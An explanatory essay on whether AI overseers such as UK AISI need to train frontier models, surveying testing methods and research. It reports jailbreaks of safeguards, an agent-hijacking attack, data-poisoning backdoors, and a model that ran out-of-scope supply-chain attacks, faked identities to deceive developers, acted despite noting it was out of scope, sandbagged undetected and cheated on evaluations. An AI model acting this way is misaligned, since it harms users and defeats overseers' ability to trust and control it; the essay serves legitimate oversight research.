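# Does an AI regulator need to build frontier models itself in order to oversee those who do?

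## What an AI overseer does and what "its own capacity" could mean

An AI overseer is a public body that examines companies that develop AI, or the models they produce. Some overseers are regulators, which can issue binding orders; others can only test, advise and publish. Their main concern is frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments worry that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and could act in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed.

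Every AI overseer starts at a disadvantage to the developer. The developer picked the training data, watched the model improve over months and employs the people who know its weak spots. The overseer usually first gets access to the model shortly before release, and has fewer staff and less computing power. Even researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of the largest government bodies of this kind, receive no information about how developers train the leading models, according to a New York Times story in The Indian Express. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists aviation safety, nuclear power, and food and drug safety as other fields where industry knows more than the state but the state still oversees it. People dispute how far an AI overseer has to close this gap with technical capacity of its own, and whether it has to train frontier models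 itself to do so.

### Building and running a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), often hundreds of billions of numbers that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, while software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into one by training it further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of outputs that people or automatic checks score highly more likely. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes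 from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Running the finished model is called inference and does not change the weights.

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and let customers query the models over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify these open-weight models.

The cost of all this is easiest to see in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A standard rule of thumb for training is

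training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per weight for each token. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Inference needs only the first two, so the number of operations needed to run a model is about 2 × parameters for each token.

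Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a single chip would need about 3,000 years to train the model, and 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks. A small model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three to four days on one chip. Once trained, Llama 3.1 405B needs about two seconds of one chip's arithmetic to produce a thousand-token answer.

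(The rule is rough. It leaves out failed runs, side experiments and most reinforcement learning, and for models that use only part of their weights on each token, one counts only that part. Outsiders also have to guess at the inputs for most of today's leading models, because the developers no longer publish them.)

### Six levels of capacity

Asking a model questions, training a small model and training a giant one require such different amounts of computing that using a single word for all three causes confusion. The unofficial scale below orders what an overseer can do, from least to most technical.

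1. Read documents and question staff. Bank supervisors work this way, and Wills proposes the same for AI: officials would go through internal risk assessments, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels.
2. Query a developer's model. The New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for anthrax instructions. It refused, so they turned a custom algorithm on it that sent thousands of automated prompts, and in the end it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.
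3. Get deeper access to the model. This can mean a version with its safeguards switched off, permission to fine-tune it (to train it a little further on chosen examples), or sight of its internals and training records. UK AISI's researchers test models without many of the restrictions that the public versions carry, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.
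4. Run and further train open-weight models. The AI Security Institute compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed ones on cyber tasks, and found them about level with frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An overseer with its own chips can study such models without asking any developer, and can retrain them too.
5. Train small or mid-sized models from scratch. An overseer could train the one-billion-parameter model above twice, leave every text about dangerous viruses out of the second run, and measure what difference that made.
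6. Train at frontier scale, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. None of the three overseers described below does this.

When politicians or researchers call for "in-house capacity", they may mean anything from level 2 to level 6. For example, in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does". That is roughly a call for levels 2 to 4, so the objection that governments should not build superhuman AI does not apply to it.

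An overseer can also reach a higher level without having reached the lower ones. Levels 1 to 3 require little spending on hardware but depend on permission, which the developer gives or a law compels, while levels 4 and 5 depend on the overseer's own money and people. A body with a supercomputer but no access agreement could train its own models and still know very little about a closed model that a company is about to release. The cost rises sharply between levels 5 and 6. By the arithmetic above, the big Llama model took about 300,000 times as much computing as the small one.

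### Three overseers and their means

UK AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British science ministry, and has no regulatory power, so it cannot approve or ban a model or compel a developer to hand one over. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and in 2026 it temporarily lost some of that access. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees, while the institute claims over 100 technical staff, which suggests a somewhat larger total. The ministry's spending plans, in DSIT (2025), gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that, enough "to maintain current operations". Mint gives £66 million as the annual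 budget, but that figure was for 2025/26, which has ended. In October 2026 the British finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for the institute, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It did not say over how many years, so the new annual budget cannot yet be calculated.

The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. Its testing agreements with developers are also voluntary, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it. According to Transformer, neither the frontier companies nor anyone else in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it. Its independence from the White House has also come into doubt. Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, the same as in each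 of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that a House committee approved in the summer of 2026 would raise that to $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer spreads the loan over two years to estimate the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. It also says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which would mean CAISSI has a few dozen people.

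Press comparisons of the two budgets disagree. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the American centre's at about one-eighth of the British figure. Neither article explains its calculation, but the difference probably comes mostly from whether the loan is counted, and a little from which British year is used. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million American total that includes the loan. The newer £60 million is $80 million, or eight times the $10 million appropriation alone. On either comparison, the American centre is tiny next to the industry it examines.

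The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator of the three. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and can evaluate a model itself, demanding access to it and its source code (Article 92). It can also call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and attaches extra duties to it. Training the Llama model in the example above took nearly four times that amount. The Commission has put the office's staff at more than 125, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so it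 isn't comparable to a count of technical staff in London.

An overseer can have legal power without technical capacity, or the reverse. The AI Act entitles the Commission to levels 1 to 3, whether or not it has the engineers to use them well. UK AISI has the engineers but no legal entitlement, so it has to ask for access.

None of these budgets would cover level 6. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour (prices fluctuate), the final training run of the big Llama model would cost about $53 million, two thirds of UK AISI's annual budget. That excludes salaries and the experiments that have to come before the final run, and the resulting model would be two years behind the frontier.

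### Can't build, can't judge?

People who want an overseer to build models argue that test results are weak evidence of what a model can do. Suppose testers try for a week to get a model to plan a cyberattack, and it fails. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have been good enough at elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. To tell which, somebody has to know how much a little more training or a better set of tools would add, and on this view people learn that by training models and watching what happens. This hands-on knowledge goes stale within months, and most of the people who have it work for the developers. An overseer without it ends up asking the company whether the test was fair. They argue that this is not much better than letting companies assess themselves, which Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, rejected when he said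 that they "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Wills warns that supervisors can become too accommodating towards the industry they watch, especially where it pays far better than the state does. An overseer that depends on companies for its models and its understanding of those models has another reason not to annoy the companies. Wills asks for enough expertise "to engage meaningfully with AI developers", which is much less than asking the state to build models itself.

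The opposing view is that a body that trains frontier models can no longer oversee them impartially. Its budget and reputation come to depend on its own model doing well, and it competes for chips and engineers with the firms it inspects. When its model misbehaves, it has a motive to be lenient about that kind of misbehaviour in general, and no other body is obviously placed to inspect it. A government that had its own frontier model and could also hold up everyone else's would have a kind of power that no private developer has. Conflicts of interest can arise even without a state-built model. Transformer points out that the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, which may at times conflict with the safety testing that CAISI does within the department. Building a model would also increase the security risk. Wills notes that supervisors' access to company information already makes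 them a target for hackers, and a government's own frontier weights would be far more valuable to steal than risk assessments.

Both arguments seem sound, but they mostly apply to different levels. The doubt about test results is a reason to employ people who have trained models, but it does not show that they must have trained frontier models or done so while working for the government. The conflict of interest is severe at level 6 and hard to find at level 4, where the overseer is fine-tuning a model that a company has already given away. To show that an overseer needs to build frontier models, the first camp would have to name an important oversight task that an overseer cannot do at levels 1 to 5, however good its staff and access.

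## Oversight tasks that access to developers' models is enough for

Much of what overseers do today requires only a developer's model and permission to test it properly (levels 2 and 3). UK AISI has no frontier model of its own, yet it has published some of the most detailed outside measurements of what these models can do, so its work is a good test of how much an overseer can do with access alone.

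### Measuring dangerous capabilities

For a capability test, the developer gives the overseer access to the model, often before release and with safeguards switched off. The overseer runs the model in a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results for the model to use in its next step. A model run this way is called an agent. The testers give it a goal and a token limit, let it run, and check whether it reached the goal. They repeat the test because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

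The simplest cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute moved on from these puzzles because they are unrealistic and fairly simple, and hardly represent the monitoring that a real defender would do. The institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

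One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

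Long chains of steps magnify small differences between models. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that every step succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance of finishing all 32 is then p³². A finishing rate of 30% corresponds to p ≈ 0.963, and a rate of 60% to p ≈ 0.984. A gain of two percentage points per step, which might come from nothing more than a better set of tools, would double the headline result. (Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry them, so the true relationship is messier.)

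The finishing rate doubled within weeks. Anthropic supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

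No one was defending either range, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that the model already had access to. UK AISI needed a harder test to learn more, and spent five months building one.

The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model had to recover the research network administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers planted no route to the goal. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and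 GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with an infrastructure fault cutting short a twelfth.

An overseer can measure a skill that it doesn't have itself, as long as the answer is easy to check. The NCSC's review had found no complete path to the test's goal, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. The testers could still recognise success, because a password hash is either right or wrong.

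Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack would be. The models' safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. A Windows feature that protects credentials was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore shows what the models can do from a foothold inside a fairly well-protected network that nobody is monitoring.

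A success on a test like this is much stronger evidence than a failure. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under those conditions is above 78%. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Even a model that succeeds only one time in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 60 attempts with it has a 95% chance of getting in. If the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, a failure is even weaker evidence, but a success still shows that the model can do the task. The complaint that outsiders cannot judge test results therefore applies mainly to reassuring findings and very little to alarming ones.

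### Testing safeguards

The overseer can test whether someone with bad intentions could get a model to use a skill it is known to have. Besides training their models to refuse, many developers add classifiers, which are separate programs that read the conversation and block it if it looks harmful. The overseer gets a version with these protections on, sometimes configured so that testers can attack one layer at a time, and looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round the protections. The most valuable find is a "universal" jailbreak, which works for many different requests.

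UK AISI records how long its experts take to find a way past a model's safeguards. That time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past every system they examined.

The time it takes to break a safeguard depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A good program may need much less time to break a safeguard that takes a human expert several hours, so a measured time means little without a description of the attacker.

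Safeguard tests can also lead to repairs. In 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre found two security flaws that at first looked impossible to exploit, then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker's instructions take over the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's account. The same summary describes UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards,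 which involved custom configurations and roughly weekly meetings.

The people who found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent specialized in cybersecurity and in attacks on AI agents. The work did not require them to have trained a large model. It did require the developer to answer their messages, because testers cannot fix the flaws they find. Testers also cannot guarantee that the next team will find no more flaws.

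### Checking what developers claim

Most major models come with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and risks. An overseer with access to the model can run its own tests and check whether the results agree with the card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One piece of evidence was a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's own use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

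UK AISI tested the same model before release and got a less reassuring result. It gave the agents a security test with a limited scope, inside a simulation that also contained software projects outside that scope. It then watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, according to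 Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so its result is weaker evidence.

This probably doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. OpenAI replayed everyday coding work, while UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to set up a situation in which misbehaviour was likely. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol may have scored lower partly because it was worse at attacking. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as a yes. UK AISI did establish that Astra's better record on ordinary tasks doesn't carry over to every setting. OpenAI amended the card on 9 September to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the card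 also credits UK AISI with finding that Astra acted out of scope even when the scope was explicit.

Outside evidence mostly supported another of OpenAI's claims, that Astra belongs at the "Critical" level of the company's cyber scale. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected, or "hardened", systems without step-by-step human guidance. The models' behaviour in Zero Energy fits that rating, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the private testing company Irregular, is more cautious. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular probably meant different things by "hardened", given what was missing from Zero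 Energy's defences. A government that read only one of these results would have judged Astra differently depending on which one it was.

This kind of checking can only test claims about how a model behaves. UK AISI could not repeat OpenAI's 54,000-task simulation without OpenAI's tasks. Testers also can't run a model to confirm what its developer says about the training data or how securely it stores the weights. To check those claims, an overseer has to go back to level 1 and read records and question staff.

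### What ordinary queries miss

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also called for outside-the-box access, meaning documents, code, data and other information about how the developer built and tested the system.

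An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, and one limited to queries has to guess where the failures are. With access to the weights, the auditor can compute how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use that to steer the search towards a failure. Fine-tuning can reveal a skill that a model hides or refuses to use, because a little training on correct examples will often bring it out, whereas a model that really lacks the skill usually needs far more. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may only reflect memorization.

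UK AISI's results illustrate a more basic problem with testing the public version of a model. If it refuses to attack a network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done so. That skill still matters, because an attacker may find a jailbreak or steal the weights. All the Astra results above required the cyber safeguards to be off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange, but none required access to the weights. An overseer can therefore learn a lot at level 3 without the most sensitive kind of access.

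Testers can also learn more from a test if they can read the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting. Eastern Eye, reporting on UK AISI's findings, says Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. A tester who saw only the attack could have attributed it to a misunderstanding.

A model's written reasoning may be becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, without being detected, it was able to do so. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mostly when it told the model to evade the monitors, and that it has not shown that Astra does so unprompted. Still, an overseer that can only read a model's reasoning is in a worse position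 than it was a year ago, which strengthens the case for letting it fine-tune models and look at their internals. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. It has also attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which no outsider could do by querying a public product.

### Budgets, deadlines and other limits

Elicitation depends partly on how much computing the testers are willing to pay for. UK AISI caps each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. It uses these tasks to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and did the same on the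 sixth once the testers removed the cap.

Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Unless an overseer keeps writing harder tasks, it therefore has to choose between a capped test that understates ability and an uncapped one that no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

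Longer tests cost more to run, but the sums are still modest. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, an overseer that ran 50 tasks ten times each would pay about $2,900 if each attempt used 2.5 million tokens and $115,000 if each used 100 million. It would pay again for each new model, and for each version of the scaffold or safeguards it wanted to compare. UK AISI can afford this, but it would be more of a strain for an American centre with a $10 million appropriation. Even $115,000 is only about 0.2% of the roughly $53 million cost of the big Llama model's final training run.

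UK AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity test, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute measured the models' abilities well but underestimated how quickly they would improve. This gives some support to the view that overseers lack a feel for where training is heading. The support would be stronger if the developers' own forecasts had been better, but nothing published about the test shows whether they were.

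Deadlines make all of this harder. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, so twelve runs of about 15 hours fit into four days. But the median run with GPT-6 Astra took almost 43 hours. At that speed, testers who found a fault like the misconfigured router after the first round would barely have time to fix it and start again.

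Test results can also mislead. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff have to check how a model succeeded, not just count successes. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which the institute called the main limitation of its supply-chain results, according to Help Net Security. More realistic conditions would help, but they bring risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in July 2026 that happened while the institute was testing agents with access to the open internet.

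### Does this make a state-built model unnecessary?

For the tasks in this section, a frontier model built by the government would have been a poor substitute for access. UK AISI could not have used it to find out whether Astra attacks targets outside its scope, so it would still have had to ask OpenAI for access to Astra. Building a model might have made the government's engineers better at elicitation or at predicting the next model, but that is an argument about staff expertise rather than about access.

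This doesn't show that access is enough for oversight in general. UK AISI's findings apply to the versions it received. One version of Mythos Preview finished a range that the other could not, so a test of an early version is an unreliable guide to the one that customers will use. UK AISI's published results for Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models as well. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with Astra under special safeguards. An overseer that first sees a model shortly before release misses that period. A developer can also stop supplying models, as UK AISI found when it temporarily lost some of its access in 2026.

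The developer also has much control over what an overseer can investigate. Unless the terms of access are set by law, the developer decides whether testers may switch off a classifier, read the model's full reasoning or fine-tune the model. Evaluators placed inside the company might see more, but they would still be working with the models the company had chosen to build and the experiments it had chosen to run.

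Questions about causes are the hardest to answer from outside. UK AISI found that Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Astra may be a better hacker, or its training may have rewarded it for reaching a goal by any available route. More runs of the finished models could help separate skill from willingness, for instance by counting attempted attacks as well as completed ones. But finding out which part of the training was responsible would require changing that part, retraining the model and comparing the results.

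## Oversight tasks that require training models, and at what scale

An experiment that isolates the effect of one factor in training needs at least two models that differ only in that factor. How much the experiment costs and how far its result applies to frontier models depend mostly on the size of the models.

A round guess for the size of a frontier training run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed and price assumed earlier, such a run would take 100,000 H100 chips almost five months and cost about $700 million.

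### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there that give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be safer, since they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

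Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

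The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

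Nobody could have learned this by querying finished models, because outsiders don't know how many poisoned documents a finished model has read. Yet the experiment needed little compute. The largest run took about 2 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 2.6 × 10¹¹ tokens), or 1/25,000 of the frontier run. By the same formula, all 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost roughly $350,000 at $2 per chip-hour, well within UK AISI's budget.

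A backdoor that made an agent sabotage its user's code might need more documents than one that made a model write gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, so they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a model that a company would release.

Who did the training also matters. Javier Rando, affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the from-scratch experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI did most of the work on further training existing models. In one experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate versions, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a small Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number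 of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

UK AISI thus helped answer a level 5 question while its lead author did mostly level 4 work. This arrangement suited a question that Anthropic also wanted answered, but a developer has less reason to lend its chips to an experiment that might embarrass it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the experiment suggested under level 5 above, which used texts about dangerous viruses. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders who wanted to know how well such filtering works therefore had to train their own models.

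The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filter, the team compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of all documents. A milder version used a small classifier to pick out the harmless documents among these and restore them. Even the most compute-intensive filtering set-up increased the total compute by less than 1%.

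The team tested the models on 868 multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons, after removing questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one got 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format that did not show the choices side by side, they scored 36% and 24%. The two models averaged about the same on general-knowledge tests.

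More importantly, the filtered models were substantially resistant to learning what they had missed, even when the team trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, because the knowledge is still in the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood further training combined with a helpful passage in the prompt. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough measure of the ability to make a weapon.

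The formula gives 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹), or 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, for each model. O'Brien and colleagues report a higher count, 3.1 × 10²², mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. That is 1/16,000 of the compute for the frontier run, or about five days on 128 H100 chips. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining. UK AISI again relied on a partner. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the pretraining, while Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the attempts to break the safeguards.

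### Safety methods in other people's hands

The inventor of a safety method picks the model, the settings and the tests, and has little reason to keep looking for failures once the method seems to work. Before recommending a method, an overseer should want to see somebody else try it.

In a good example from *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training a model on false documents about biology would protect it better than filtering alone. Anthropic had reported changing a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, which another model writes to order. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite thousands of papers, once with errors that a layman wouldn't notice and once with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. They found no convincing benefit, and on several tests the false documents raised the models' scores.

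This does not refute Anthropic's result. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their documents were too disconnected to implant a coherent false belief, and that training on so much biological-sounding text made the models better at guessing. A failed replication is as ambiguous as a failed capability test, but this one showed that a competent team can try the method and fail. A regulator would want to know that before making the method compulsory.

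Many such checks need no pretraining. The same team tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It protected against ordinary prompts about as well as filtering did. But the protection quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without noticing. An overseer could run this test on any open-weight model, at level 4.

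O'Brien and colleagues also examined two small models from another team, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That filtering gave little protection against further training, and bad examples in the prompt more easily led the filtered model to misbehave. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but fails for general conduct such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal. If they are right, a rule requiring developers to remove "harmful content" in general would do much less good than one aimed at specific technical knowledge.

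### Further training of open-weight models

A developer cannot take back published weights, so an open-weight model's skills at release are weak evidence of what others may later train it to do. An overseer needs to know how quickly a dangerous skill grows with further training, and whether it levels off.

The overseer can measure this by doing the training itself under secure conditions and testing the model at intervals. In *Deep Ignorance*, each attempt to restore the missing knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips. By the formula, the same number of tokens would require about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly $1,000 of chip time. (The weights would have to be spread over many chips, so the practical cost would be higher.)

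The chips cost less than the rest of the work. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material, and they cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the fairly harmless biology dataset and tests they used. An overseer has the same problem, because if it trains the model on poor material and nothing happens, it learns little about what an expert could achieve. It therefore needs specialists in the dangerous subject as well as in AI, and it has to guess how much effort a real attacker would make.

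None of this requires training a model from scratch. The harder problem is timing. It is best to discover that a model is easy to turn into a weapon before its developer publishes it, but until then the overseer needs the developer's permission to test it, as with a closed model.

### Checking what a developer trained

A developer may claim that it filtered its data, or that a training run stayed below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The surest check would be to repeat the whole run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined.

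In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed repeating only a sample of the training run, an idea from earlier research on proving who trained a model. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The overseer loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next stretch, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

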